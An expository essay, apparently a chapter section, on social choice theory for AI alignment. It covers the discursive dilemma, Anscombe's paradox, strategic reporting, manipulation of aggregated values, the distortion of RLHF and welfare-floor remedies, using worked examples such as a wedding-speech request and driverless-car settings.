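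The "voters" are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, though the mathematics also applies to people. Each answer is a point in space, and each voter prefers answers that lie further in a particular direction. Training finds the scores with the lowest loss, a total penalty for disagreeing with the voters' comparisons.

Most of their results are negative. They prove that the usual loss, and a broad class of similar ones, can violate both requirements even if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their example needs only three voters. Two share a ranking, and the third reverses it except for one pair of nearly identical answers, which all three rank the same way. The best-fitting model ranks that pair the opposite way. Large differences in score increase the loss when voters disagree, and pairs of answers that lie far apart or occur often influence the fit more, so the model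 can reverse a small but unanimous preference. They also prove that small neural networks of a certain kind can violate unanimity.

Better data solve part of the problem. If the comparisons cover every direction evenly and the two answers in each pair are always equally far apart, a linear reward model satisfies unanimity under some further assumptions. Even with these idealised data, it can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

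The older remedy is to train on the majority's choice for each pair of answers. In the setting that Halpern and colleagues analyse, where the model can give each answer any score, this reproduces the majority ranking when that ranking is consistent. Real reward models compute scores from shared features, so changing one answer's score also changes others. Developers who say that their model follows the majority would therefore need to compare its scores with actual majority votes on answers that they did not use in training.

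## Linked questions: how majority verdicts can contradict each other

Majority rule can also fail when every question has only two answers, because moral verdicts rest on reasons. A system that polls people about many acts, and about what makes them right or wrong, needs results that don't contradict each other.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a wedding speech that tells the story of the groom's arrest as a student. The developers ask three respondents about it. All three agree that telling the story is permissible if and only if it is harmless and the groom has consented to it. Dina thinks that it is harmless and that the groom consented when he told his friends to say whatever they liked. Emil agrees that it is harmless but doesn't count that remark as consent. Farah counts the remark as consent but expects the story to upset the groom's new family.

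| Respondent | Harmless? | Consented to? | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each respondent is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other. By majority vote, the story meets both conditions for being permissible, but it is not permissible.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The current literature grew out of a 1986 article by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager about courts with several judges. In such a court, one majority may find that there was a valid contract and another that the defendant broke it, yet a majority may still find that the defendant is not liable. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Guilbaud in 1952 and Vacca in 1922.

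### When majorities contradict each other

May's theorem supports majority rule on each question taken alone, but it does not guarantee that the answers to different questions will be compatible. Two majority verdicts cannot contradict each other, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who would have to hold both views. Three majorities, however, may have no member in common. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) explains that majority verdicts can therefore contradict each other whenever three or more answers cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. For example, "harmless", "consented to" and "not permissible" form such a set if every harmless act that is consented to is permissible.

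With more conditions, a group can unanimously reject a proposal even though a majority accepts each condition for it. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different claim, so every claim has a two-to-one majority, yet all three employees vote against the purchase.

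Asking more people does not necessarily remove the contradiction. Suppose 60% of a very large group think the wedding story is harmless, 60% think the groom consented, and people's answers to the two questions are unrelated. Only 36% accept both conditions, so 64% say the story is impermissible. Even with 70% support for each condition, only 49% accept both. The contradiction disappears if the same people tend to accept both conditions. List says it is an empirical question whether a real group's judgements are similar enough to avoid it.

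### The List–Pettit theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit asked whether some other rule could avoid these contradictions. They consider a group of $n \geq 2$ people and a list of propositions $X$ that includes at least $P$, $Q$, "$P$ and $Q$", and the negation of "$P$ and $Q$". In the example, $P$ is "harmless", $Q$ is "consented to", and "$P$ and $Q$" is equivalent to "permissible".

Each person accepts some of the propositions in $X$. Their judgements are *complete* if they accept every proposition or its negation, *consistent* if they never accept both, and *deductively closed* if they accept every proposition in $X$ that follows from others they accept. An aggregation rule $F$ turns everyone's judgements into a collective set, which must also be complete, consistent and deductively closed. List and Pettit impose three conditions on $F$:

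- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed individual judgements.
- Anonymity: the same condition as in May's theorem, applied to judgements.
- Systematicity: the collective verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition. Formally, there is a function $f: \{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\}$ such that the group accepts $\varphi$ exactly when $f(\delta_1(\varphi), \ldots, \delta_n(\varphi)) = 1$, where $\delta_i(\varphi)$ is 1 if person $i$ accepts $\varphi$ and 0 if not.

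Their theorem is that no rule satisfies all three conditions and always produces judgements of the required kind.

The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of people who accept a proposition matters. The rule must therefore treat propositions with equal support alike. In the example, "harmless", "consented to" and "not permissible" each have two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "permissible", which implies "harmless", a proposition it has rejected.

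For any larger odd number of people, the three propositions still have equal support if the added people are split equally between those who say yes to everything and those who say no to everything. For an even number, the group can split evenly between "permissible" and "not permissible", so the rule must accept both or neither.

Systematicity is the most disputable condition. It requires the rule to treat reasons and conclusions alike, but one might think that a conclusion should depend on the group's judgements about the reasons. Giving up only anonymity is worse, because only dictatorships then remain, according to a later result by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees that List reports.

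### Why this is not Arrow's theorem again

Arrow's theorem concerns one choice among at least three options, while this one concerns several linked questions with two answers each. List and Pettit compare the two results in a companion paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), and find that neither follows straightforwardly from the other.

To apply Arrow's theorem, one could treat each consistent set of answers as an option, but people would then have to rank the sets. Emil's answers show only which set he ranks first, not whether he would rather have the group accept Dina's answers or Farah's.

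When people supply full rankings, either paradox can occur without the other. Suppose Emil ranks Farah's answers second, Farah ranks Dina's second, and Dina ranks Farah's second. Emil and Farah then prefer Farah's answers to Dina's, and Dina and Farah prefer Farah's answers to Emil's. If everyone also prefers Farah's answers to rejecting both conditions, they beat every alternative, so there is no majority cycle. The answers to the separate questions still produce the discursive dilemma.

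Translating rankings into judgements works better than the reverse. A ranking is a set of linked judgements such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than C", so in a majority cycle the majority judgements contradict each other. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties from a more general theorem about judgements. The 2002 theorem is different. It also requires the rule to be anonymous and to treat every proposition the same way, but does not require it to respect unanimity.

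### Losing most of the time

Majority verdicts can be consistent with each other and still displease most people when taken together. Suppose five people vote separately on whether a chatbot may write violent fiction, give opinions on political parties and imitate a user's dead relative.

| Voter | Violent fiction | Political opinions | Dead relative | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
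| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

Each proposal passes, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the three results. Most voters therefore lose on most issues. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in 1976, and Plus magazine gives an example with the same pattern. A developer who followed the majority on every setting could find that most users thought most of the chatbot's settings were wrong.

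This isn't a logical contradiction, and reversing the results would not obviously be fairer. If the chatbot refused all three requests, voters 1, 2 and 3 would each lose only once, but voters 4 and 5 would lose every time. Issue-by-issue majority voting keeps the total number of losing votes as low as possible, at 6 out of 15 here, but the paradox arises because voters 1, 2 and 3 cast all six.

Wagner (1983) shows in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning sides contain, on average, at least three-quarters of the voters. The paradox requires more than half the voters to lose on more than half the issues, so more than a quarter of all votes must be losing votes. With winning sides that large, at most a quarter are. A generalisation in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* implies that if winning sides average 90%, at most a fifth of the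 voters can disagree with more than half the results. Laffond and Laine (2013) prove that the paradox also cannot occur if no two voters' answers differ too much. Neither condition is likely to hold for the divisive questions on which developers most want guidance.

### Ways out, and what they cost

Several methods avoid the contradiction about the wedding speech, but they don't agree on the verdict.

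| Method | Harmless? | Consented to? | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the conclusion | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| Fixed order: permissible, harmless, consented to | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed order: permissible, consented to, harmless | No | Yes | No |
| Nearest consistent set | Three-way tie | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |

*Voting on reasons* means taking a majority vote on each condition and deducing the verdict from the results. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that developers can design such a procedure so that its results are always consistent and complete. In this example, it overrules Emil and Farah, who both think the story is impermissible. The method also requires agreement on which propositions are the reasons. A court can look this up in the law, but List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may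 be another's conclusion. Farah might be surer that the story is wrong than about what counts as consent. She could then reason backwards and conclude that an offhand remark can't have been consent to this.

*Voting on conclusions* respects the majority's verdict but leaves the group with no view about the reasons. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that this method may be enough in law but not for linked questions in general. If the next user asks whether the groom consented, the developers must vote again, and the majority's answer may conflict with the earlier verdict.

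With a *fixed order*, the group votes on one question at a time and accepts any answer that follows logically from earlier ones. If the respondents first decide that the story is impermissible and then that it is harmless, it follows that the groom did not consent, although two of the three think he did. If they vote on consent second, it follows that the story is harmful instead. Whoever chooses the order can therefore choose the explanation, and can also change the verdict by putting the reasons first. List observes that an order may be justified when some propositions have a higher status than others, as constitutional law has over ordinary law. The developers have no comparable basis for deciding whether harm comes before consent.

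The *nearest consistent set* is the consistent set of answers with the fewest total differences from everybody's answers. Dina's answers differ from Emil's on two questions and from Farah's on two, a total of 4. Emil's and Farah's answers also total 4 each, while answering no to everything totals 5. The three respondents' answers therefore tie, and the method doesn't determine which to choose. *Iterative Judgment Aggregation* (2016) warns that ties are common with rules for combining judgements, that there is little research on breaking them, and that results are often hard to compute. The result also depends on which questions are asked. If the developers add "May the chatbot help?", and everyone answers as they did for "permissible", Dina's total rises to 6 and the others' only to 5 each. The method now rejects the story because the developers asked nearly the same question twice.

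A supermajority rule avoids the contradiction by accepting fewer claims. If each accepted claim needs more than two-thirds of the votes, fewer than a third of the people reject any one of them, so at least one person accepts all three. That person's views are consistent, so the three claims are too. But in the example no claim has more than two-thirds support, so the group reaches no view on any of them. With nine conditions instead of two, the threshold would have to be 90%.

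None of this is necessary if the respondents can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of people, the majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle, who is consistent. Dina, Emil and Farah can't form such a line because each of them disagrees with the other two on one question, so all three would have to stand at one of its two ends.

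### Asking about cases or about principles

Developers already choose between these methods when they decide what to ask people. Comparing finished answers, as in RLHF, is close to voting on conclusions, while writing a constitution is closer to voting on reasons. The same three respondents could produce a chatbot that refuses to help with the speech or one that writes it, depending on what they were asked.

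Condorcet's theorem gives some support to voting on the reasons rather than the conclusion. Suppose the story is harmless and the groom did consent, each of 101 respondents has a 60% chance of being right about each condition, and all their judgements are independent. The majority then has a 98% chance of being right about each condition, so voting on the reasons gives the correct verdict about 96% of the time. But each respondent has only a 36% chance of accepting both conditions, so a majority vote on the conclusion is correct less than 1% of the time.

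If the groom had not consented, both methods would very probably give the correct verdict. Voting on conclusions makes it harder to permit an act that has to pass several tests, which may suit developers who would much rather refuse a permissible request than help with a wrong one. The calculation also assumes the respondents know which conditions matter.

A poll about general principles may hide the disagreement. Dina, Emil and Farah all accept that harmlessness and consent make the story permissible. Developers who asked only about that principle would find full agreement, and the chatbot would then have to decide for itself what counts as harm or consent. The calculation requires respondents to vote on reasons by saying whether each condition holds in particular cases.

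Conitzer and colleagues sketch a system that would ask for both. Respondents would justify their rankings of answers by saying how well each answer satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to rate answers on each principle separately and to combine the ratings. This would give it reasons for its verdicts but would not remove the dilemma. All three respondents combine harm and consent in the same way, so the system would presumably learn to require that both principles be met. If it applied that rule to the majority's views about harm and consent, it would permit the story, which two of the three respondents oppose.

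The dilemma matters more for a system that must explain its decisions. A chatbot that follows the majority's verdict should refuse to help with the speech. If the user asks why, it can't say that the story is harmful or that the groom didn't consent, since most respondents reject each explanation. It could truthfully reply that most people object, some for one reason and some for the other, but that gives the user no reason that the majority accepts.

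People also expect such a system to treat like cases alike. Suppose a tenant wants help exaggerating a complaint about a landlord, and a landlord wants help exaggerating one about a tenant. The first respondent thinks the cases are alike and would help both. The second thinks they differ because landlords have more power, and would help only the tenant. The third thinks the cases are alike and would help neither. By two to one in each vote, the group would help the tenant, refuse the landlord and judge the cases alike.

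If everyone agreed that the cases were alike, and the same people judged both, the majority would treat them alike too. In data for chatbots, different annotators often judge different answers, so the verdicts can be inconsistent even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose 60% of people would help both the tenant and the landlord and 40% would help neither. If a different randomly chosen person judges each case, the two verdicts differ 48% of the time, although nobody would treat the cases differently.

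### How legislatures cope

Legislatures face the same problem, though a defender of the democracy argument can reply that democracy works anyway. List and Pettit illustrate the problem with an imaginary party whose members vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. A different majority could decide each vote, and the three decisions together could commit the party to a budget that doesn't add up.

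The first way legislatures limit these contradictions is through drafting. Members usually vote on a bill that someone has written to be consistent. In the British Parliament, a committee can amend the bill clause by clause, but the House then votes on it as a whole. If most members dislike the amended bill, as the employees disliked the purchase even though every premise had majority support, they can reject it. Drafters have considerable influence under this system because members mostly choose between the drafters' text and no change.

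Parties do something similar before an election when they combine their positions into a programme. Leaders can drop a promise that conflicts with the others, and voters can punish them if they choose badly. But a programme can override majorities on individual issues. Suppose one party promises to allow all three of the chatbot's disputed uses and another promises to forbid them all. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with the second party on two of the three issues, so it wins the election 3–2 and forbids all three uses, even though a majority wanted to allow each one.

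When two conflicting laws get through the legislature, judges can apply the one with higher status or interpret one narrowly enough to leave room for the other. But judges face the dilemma in their own decisions too, which is where Kornhauser and Sager found it. Appeal courts commonly decide the outcome by majority and let judges who agree on it publish different reasons. The parties get a verdict, but lower courts may have to guess what principle it established.

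The reply therefore shows that contradictory majorities need not ruin a system of government. It gives less support to premise 4, that acting on the majority of collected judgements is relevantly like voting, because a legislature does not simply enact the results of separate polls. A legislature can also leave a question without a law and let people decide for themselves, whereas a chatbot has to respond to each request, even if only by refusing.

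Developers could copy some of these arrangements by having editors turn the poll results into a consistent set of principles and verdicts, showing respondents where their majorities conflicted, and asking them to accept or reject the whole set. Choosing among several complete sets would demand more of respondents and could produce a majority cycle. But if the editors resolve the conflicts and nobody votes on the result, the editors rather than the majority have decided whether the chatbot will help with the wedding speech.

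## Minorities, strength of preference and strategic answers

People who are outvoted may have a serious complaint even when the majority's verdicts are consistent. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* in 1787 that popular government lets a majority sacrifice other citizens' rights to a shared passion or interest. Alexis de Tocqueville asked in *Democracy in America* (1835) where someone wronged by the majority could turn, since the majority forms public opinion, elects the legislature and sits on the juries. John Stuart Mill warned against the "tyranny of the majority" in *On Liberty* (1859) and added that public opinion can oppress people without help from the law.

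The phrase "tyranny of the majority" covers two different wrongs. The first is that a group loses repeatedly on most of the questions that matter to it, which makes it a persistent minority. If 70 people in a town belong to one church and 30 to another, and every dispute divides them by church, the 30 lose every vote. (Some groups cannot vote at all, like the immigrants whose citizenship applications Swiss towns used to decide by ballot.) The second wrong is that a weak preference of many people overrides a grave interest of a few, which can happen in a single vote.

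Suppose a new setting for driverless cars would shorten journeys for 51 people and put 49 others at greater risk. Each of the 51 gains 1 unit of welfare and each of the 49 loses 10. If everyone votes for what is better for them, the setting wins under majority rule, with a total gain of 51 units and a total loss of 490.

Either wrong can occur without the other. The 30 churchgoers could lose every vote even if nothing important was at stake. And if every decision had the same gains and losses as the one about cars, but a different 51 people were chosen at random to benefit each time, there would be no persistent minority, but everyone would lose an average of 4.39 units per vote ($0.51 \times 1 - 0.49 \times 10$).

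### How much welfare a vote can lose

May's theorem concerns rules that consider only which option each person prefers, so no rule it covers can take account of the difference between 1 and 10. Social choice theorists call the resulting loss *distortion*. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give every option a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, which measures how good it is for them. A rule's distortion is then the worst value, over all possible populations, of

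$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best option}}{\text{average utility of the option the rule chooses}}.$$

A rule with a distortion of 1 always picks the option with the highest average utility. A rule with a distortion of 5 can pick an option with only a fifth of that average.

In the example, suppose the 51 rate the new setting 0.1 and the old one 0, while the 49 rate the new setting 0 and the old one 1. The new setting averages 0.051 and the old one 0.49, so majority rule achieves about a tenth of the average it could have. The 51 would vote the same way however weak their preference was, so the ratio of the old setting's average to the new one's has no upper limit.

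The ratio depends on where the scale starts. If the 51 rated the new setting 1 and the old one 0.9, the loss from the vote would still be 0.439 units per person, but the ratio would fall from 9.6 to 1.9. A large distortion shows that a rule can do badly in some population, but not that it usually does.

### Comparing one person's loss with another's

These calculations assume that a unit means the same for everyone. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and that anyone who compares them is making a value judgement. People still compare them confidently when the difference is large. For example, hardly anyone doubts that a broken leg is worse for a pedestrian than a minute's delay is for a passenger.

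Rough comparisons are often enough. The new setting does more harm than good in total if each loser loses more than 1.04 times what each winner gains, so the conclusion holds even if the true figure is 3 or 30 instead of 10. Comparisons are harder when the stakes are similar, or when people value such different things that nobody agrees on a common measure.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a society's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the society is indifferent between options whenever all its members are, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities (explained in Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*). This theorem is sometimes thought to help, but it leaves the weights open, and choosing them means deciding how much one person's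 gain counts against another's loss.

Moral judgements also raise the question of what kind of strength should count. A respondent may feel strongly about a rule that will never affect them. Mill thought there was no more parity between a person's feeling for their own opinion and the feeling of someone offended by it than between an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it. If he was right, designers who want to protect the minority should look at what its members stand to lose. A poll of moral judgements does not collect that information, however precisely it measures conviction.

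Ordinary comparison data don't measure conviction well either. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each annotator compares two answers only once, a population in which everyone is indifferent can produce the same 50–50 result as one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to tell such populations apart under certain assumptions, and the time people take to answer may also indicate how much they care.

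### Two groups and an average

The car that Noothigattu and colleagues designed uses averaged weights instead of votes, so it might treat minorities differently. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study this with a simplified population of two groups, with identical preferences within each group. They represent the groups' weights as arrows of equal length, called *preference vectors*. A group prefers whichever of two outcomes lies further in the direction of its arrow.

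The angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. Groups whose arrows are 90 degrees apart then disagree about half of all decisions, and groups whose arrows point in opposite directions disagree about all of them.

Let the minority be a share $\alpha$ of the population, and let $\omega$ be the angle between the two arrows. The averaged arrow lies somewhere between them, at an angle $\varphi$ from the majority's, where

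$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha\sin\omega}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\omega}.$$

The car's choice differs from the majority's in a share $\varphi/180°$ of all decisions, and in each of these it matches the minority's. The groups disagree about a share $\omega/180°$ of all decisions, so the minority wins $\varphi/\omega$ of the disputes. For a 30% minority at 90 degrees, $\tan\varphi = 0.3/0.7$, so $\varphi$ is about 23.2 degrees and the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%. At 150 degrees, $\varphi$ is 18.8 degrees and the minority wins about 13%.

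| Angle between the groups | Decisions in dispute | Disputes a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share of the population (29.6% in the first row), and it wins least when it disagrees most with the majority. When two arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the shorter contribution mostly cancels part of the longer one, so the average points close to the majority's direction.

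Feffer and colleagues present this as a problem for averaging, but majority voting would be worse. If the groups voted on each decision, the 30% would lose every dispute at every angle. A designer who wanted to protect minorities and could use only these two methods would have a reason to average.

The model ignores variation within each group, although Feffer and colleagues say that including it would not simply make the problems disappear. It also ignores differences in the size of people's weights. If the minority's arrow were twice as long as the majority's and at 90 degrees to it, the minority would win about 45% of disputes. In the Moral Machine data, people get large weights by answering very consistently, so a minority with rigid views could have more influence than expected for its size, and a hesitant minority could have less.

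### When the groups answer strategically

So far both groups have reported their true preferences, but averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks pedestrians matter slightly more than passengers could answer every dilemma as if only pedestrians mattered, to pull the average further towards protecting pedestrians.

Feffer and colleagues analyse this as a game in which each group may report any arrow of the standard length and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true arrow. They look for a *pure strategy Nash equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which neither group could do better by changing only its own report.

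Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly where the majority wants. With the 30% minority at 90 degrees, the majority can report an arrow tilted about 25 degrees from its true direction, away from the minority's. The sideways parts of the two contributions then cancel, and the average matches the majority's true preferences. The minority's share of disputes falls from 26% to zero. The minority can do no better by changing its report, so this outcome is stable.

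By the same reasoning, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome. If it lost any, it could change its report and win them all, so the outcome would not be stable.

A stable outcome exists only if

$$\omega < 180° - \arcsin\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

The limit is about 155 degrees for a 30% minority and about 125 degrees for a 45% minority. Beyond it, the groups are so nearly opposed that when the majority tilts its report away from the minority on one side, the minority can do better by pulling the average round the other side. The majority then has a reason to tilt the other way, and so on. Nobody can predict where the car's behaviour would settle, because there is no pair of reports that both groups would want to keep.

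Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members could answer strategically without conspiring, as long as each knew the direction of the average and the size of the groups. But one of 1.3 million players on a website has almost no effect on the average and little reason to work out the best lie. The result is more worrying for a poll that people know will control real cars, especially if a motoring organisation or a pedestrians' charity tells its members how to answer. Averaging would then give the minority no more protection than majority voting.

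### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Other aggregation rules also give people reasons to misreport their views. In the earlier example, three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. If two of the three A supporters falsely rank B last, B drops to 5 points and A wins.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem is almost unavoidable. Let $f$ be a rule that picks a single winner from any set of individual rankings $R_1, \ldots, R_n$, without using chance. The rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking. Formally, for every person $i$, every set of true rankings and every false ranking $R_i'$,

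$$f(R_1,\ldots,R_i,\ldots,R_n) \succsim_i f(R_1,\ldots,R_i',\ldots,R_n).$$

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three options can win, the only voting rules under which no one can gain by misreporting their preferences are dictatorships, in which one person's favourite among those options always wins.

The theorem does not apply to majority rule between two options, because it requires at least three. With two options, the only false report is a vote for the option you like less, and under majority rule such a vote can never help the option you like more. Wojtowicz and colleagues extend this result to systems that make many such decisions. Honest voting is still the best strategy if a separate vote settles each decision and a person's welfare is the sum of their gains and losses from all the decisions.

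Majority rule loses this advantage when the answer to one question determines the answer to another. In the wedding speech example, Emil thought that the story was harmless, but that telling it was wrong because the groom had not consented. If the group votes on the reasons, it permits the story. Emil can prevent this by falsely voting that the story is harmful, which gives that answer a two-to-one majority.

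Tactical voting can improve the result, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. When 52 people wanted a car to hit a barrier and split their votes between two barriers, plurality rule kept the car on course. If the 26 who chose the barrier on the right had voted tactically for the one on the left, the car would have hit a barrier, as most people wanted. But respondents can vote tactically only if they know roughly how others will vote, so the method favours people with better information. Tactical voting also makes the data less useful to designers who want to know what people really think.

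### Changing who is counted and what they believe

A strategyproof rule gives people no reason to lie, but it doesn't stop someone from changing who answers. If a poll of 100 people comes out 52 to 48, a designer can reverse the result by finding a reason to exclude five of the 52.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists many ways to manipulate aggregate societal values. Designers can count only their allies, ask loaded questions, or choose an aggregation rule because they know whom it will favour. Each choice may be defensible on its own, so a designer can pick the one that gives the desired result and still justify it. Outsiders can hack the system or pressure its designers.

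Others can change who the system counts without changing the system itself. Baum gives the example of White Americans, including members of the Ku Klux Klan, who used violence to keep Black Americans from voting. He adds that people can tell political rivals the wrong day to vote, or refuse employees time off on election day. In his most extreme case, an AI system follows the values of everyone alive, which gives a state a motive to kill the people who disagree with it. Past killings would also affect such a system. European colonisation greatly reduced the number of Indigenous people in the Americas, so their values would get less weight today than if the genocide had not happened. If designers counted AI systems as members of society, somebody could win a vote by copying software.

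Changing what people believe has the same effect on the result. Baum counts propaganda and forced assimilation as manipulation, but his definition is broad enough to include ethics teaching, which he thinks is generally a good form of it. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influences from bad ones. They can't get it from the poll, because the standard affects the poll's result. This makes it harder to defend a poll as a way of avoiding contested moral judgements, which was the attraction of premise 1.

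Elections also suffer from propaganda and voter suppression, as a defender of the democracy argument can point out. But parties that expect to lose from a crooked election have a strong motive to expose it, whereas most people whose views are missing from a chatbot's training data have no way of knowing that they are missing.

### Does RLHF serve the average user?

Gölz and colleagues apply the idea of distortion to chatbots. They ask whether RLHF, which fits a single set of scores to everyone's comparisons, produces answers that are good for users on average. They consider this a minimal requirement, because a chatbot could meet it and still treat some groups badly.

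They assume that each user has their own utilities and chooses between two answers with some randomness. The chance that a user prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}},$$

where $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ are that user's utilities and $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them.

The randomness is useful because it carries information about strength of preference. In the car example, the 51 people who favour the new setting gain 0.1 from it, and the other 49 lose 1. If $\beta$ is 5, the 51 choose the new setting only 62% of the time, while the 49 almost always choose the old one. The new setting therefore wins 32% of comparisons, and the old setting, which is the better option, ranks first. If $\beta$ is 50, both groups answer almost without error, so the new setting wins 50.7% of comparisons and the answers contain almost no information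 about strength.

This helps to explain why the losses grow with $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$. Nash learning from human feedback, in which two models compete to give the answer people prefer, achieves this minimum. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about $\beta$ and at most a constant times $\beta^2$ if developers don't limit how far the model can move from its original behaviour. If they do limit it, as they do in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. It can even be unbounded if the two answers in each comparison are not chosen independently.

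In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". They study RLHF with *reward clipping*, which keeps the scores within set limits, and focus on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and the answers the model gave before RLHF. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so she is partly refining her own result.

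A small example shows why that mismatch matters. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and a question has three possible answers. Answer A has a utility of 0.2 for everyone. Answer B has a utility of 1 for half the users and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.5. Answer C has a utility of 0 for everyone. A wins 88% of comparisons against C, while B wins only 75%, because half the users see no difference between B and C. If most of the training comparisons involve C, RLHF gives A the higher score. But if the original model would only ever give A or B, only the comparison between those two matters, and B wins it 56% of the time.

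Both papers can be right, because the exponential result covers the worst possible original model, however poorly it matches the training data, and does not assume clipping. Which result applies better to a particular chatbot depends on where its comparisons came from and how its developers limited the scores. Users must also choose roughly as the formula assumes, and as with the Moral Machine, they may hesitate without having a weak preference.

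Both papers measure success by average utility, which is a contestable aim. In the example, B has the higher average but gives half the users nothing, while A gives everyone something. Someone worried about minorities might well want the chatbot to choose A.

### Three remedies

Designers could replace the average with a *median*, taking the middle value of each weight separately. One person can't shift a median by exaggerating, because an extreme report counts only as being on one side of the middle. Feffer and colleagues note that this makes the method strategyproof for individuals, though not always for groups that coordinate. But in their two-group model, if 70% of people have the same weights, the median always equals those weights, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

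A second remedy is to choose one person at random and follow that person's preferences, which theorists call *random dictatorship*. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes on average, at every angle. Respondents have no reason to lie, because their answers matter only if they are chosen, and then they get what they asked for. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that don't use chance.

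Gibbard himself found the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. It ignores everyone except the person selected, who may have cruel or ill-informed views. If designers draw one person for all decisions, the minority has a 30% chance of deciding every case. If they draw a new person each time, the minority gets a steadier share of the decisions, but the system may treat identical cases differently.

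RLHF may already resemble this method in one respect. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model that is fitted to pooled comparisons, and chooses between answers with the probabilities it has learned, has the same average effect on people's welfare as one that follows a randomly chosen annotator each time. The proof assumes that everyone's utilities depend on the same features and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. Training the model further towards the highest-scoring answers would remove the equivalence.

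Random dictatorship takes little account of how strongly people feel. Suppose 99 people would save a minute each from a decision that would kill one person. If people voted for what suited them, a randomly chosen voter would approve it 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the method can lose an unlimited amount of welfare in cases like this. In four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and the Moral Machine, they found only limited losses, because no small group cared intensely about something that most people mildly opposed.

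A third remedy deals directly with large losses. Designers could maximise total welfare on condition that nobody's welfare falls below a floor:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to } U_n \geq b_n \text{ for every person } n,$$

where $U_n$ is a person's welfare, $w_n$ their weight and $b_n$ their floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximising total welfare after giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their floors. If designers set everyone's floor as high as they can without making it impossible to meet, the system makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

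One study tested welfare floors on the chatbot preferences of 2,387 annotators. Without a floor, some annotators were worse off than with a model that chose at random, whether the system maximised total welfare, used RLHF or followed a random annotator. Floors removed the worst losses, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of that fall came from a small number of annotators whose preferences were hard to satisfy without lowering other people's welfare.

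A few people who fall below the floor may have unusual needs that deserve expensive protection, as disabled pedestrians do. But a few people who want the chatbot to insult everyone else would also fall below it, and the method cannot distinguish the two cases. A rule based only on the worst-off person can also be unreasonable because it would impose a loss of 9 units on each of 99 people to spare one person a loss of 10.

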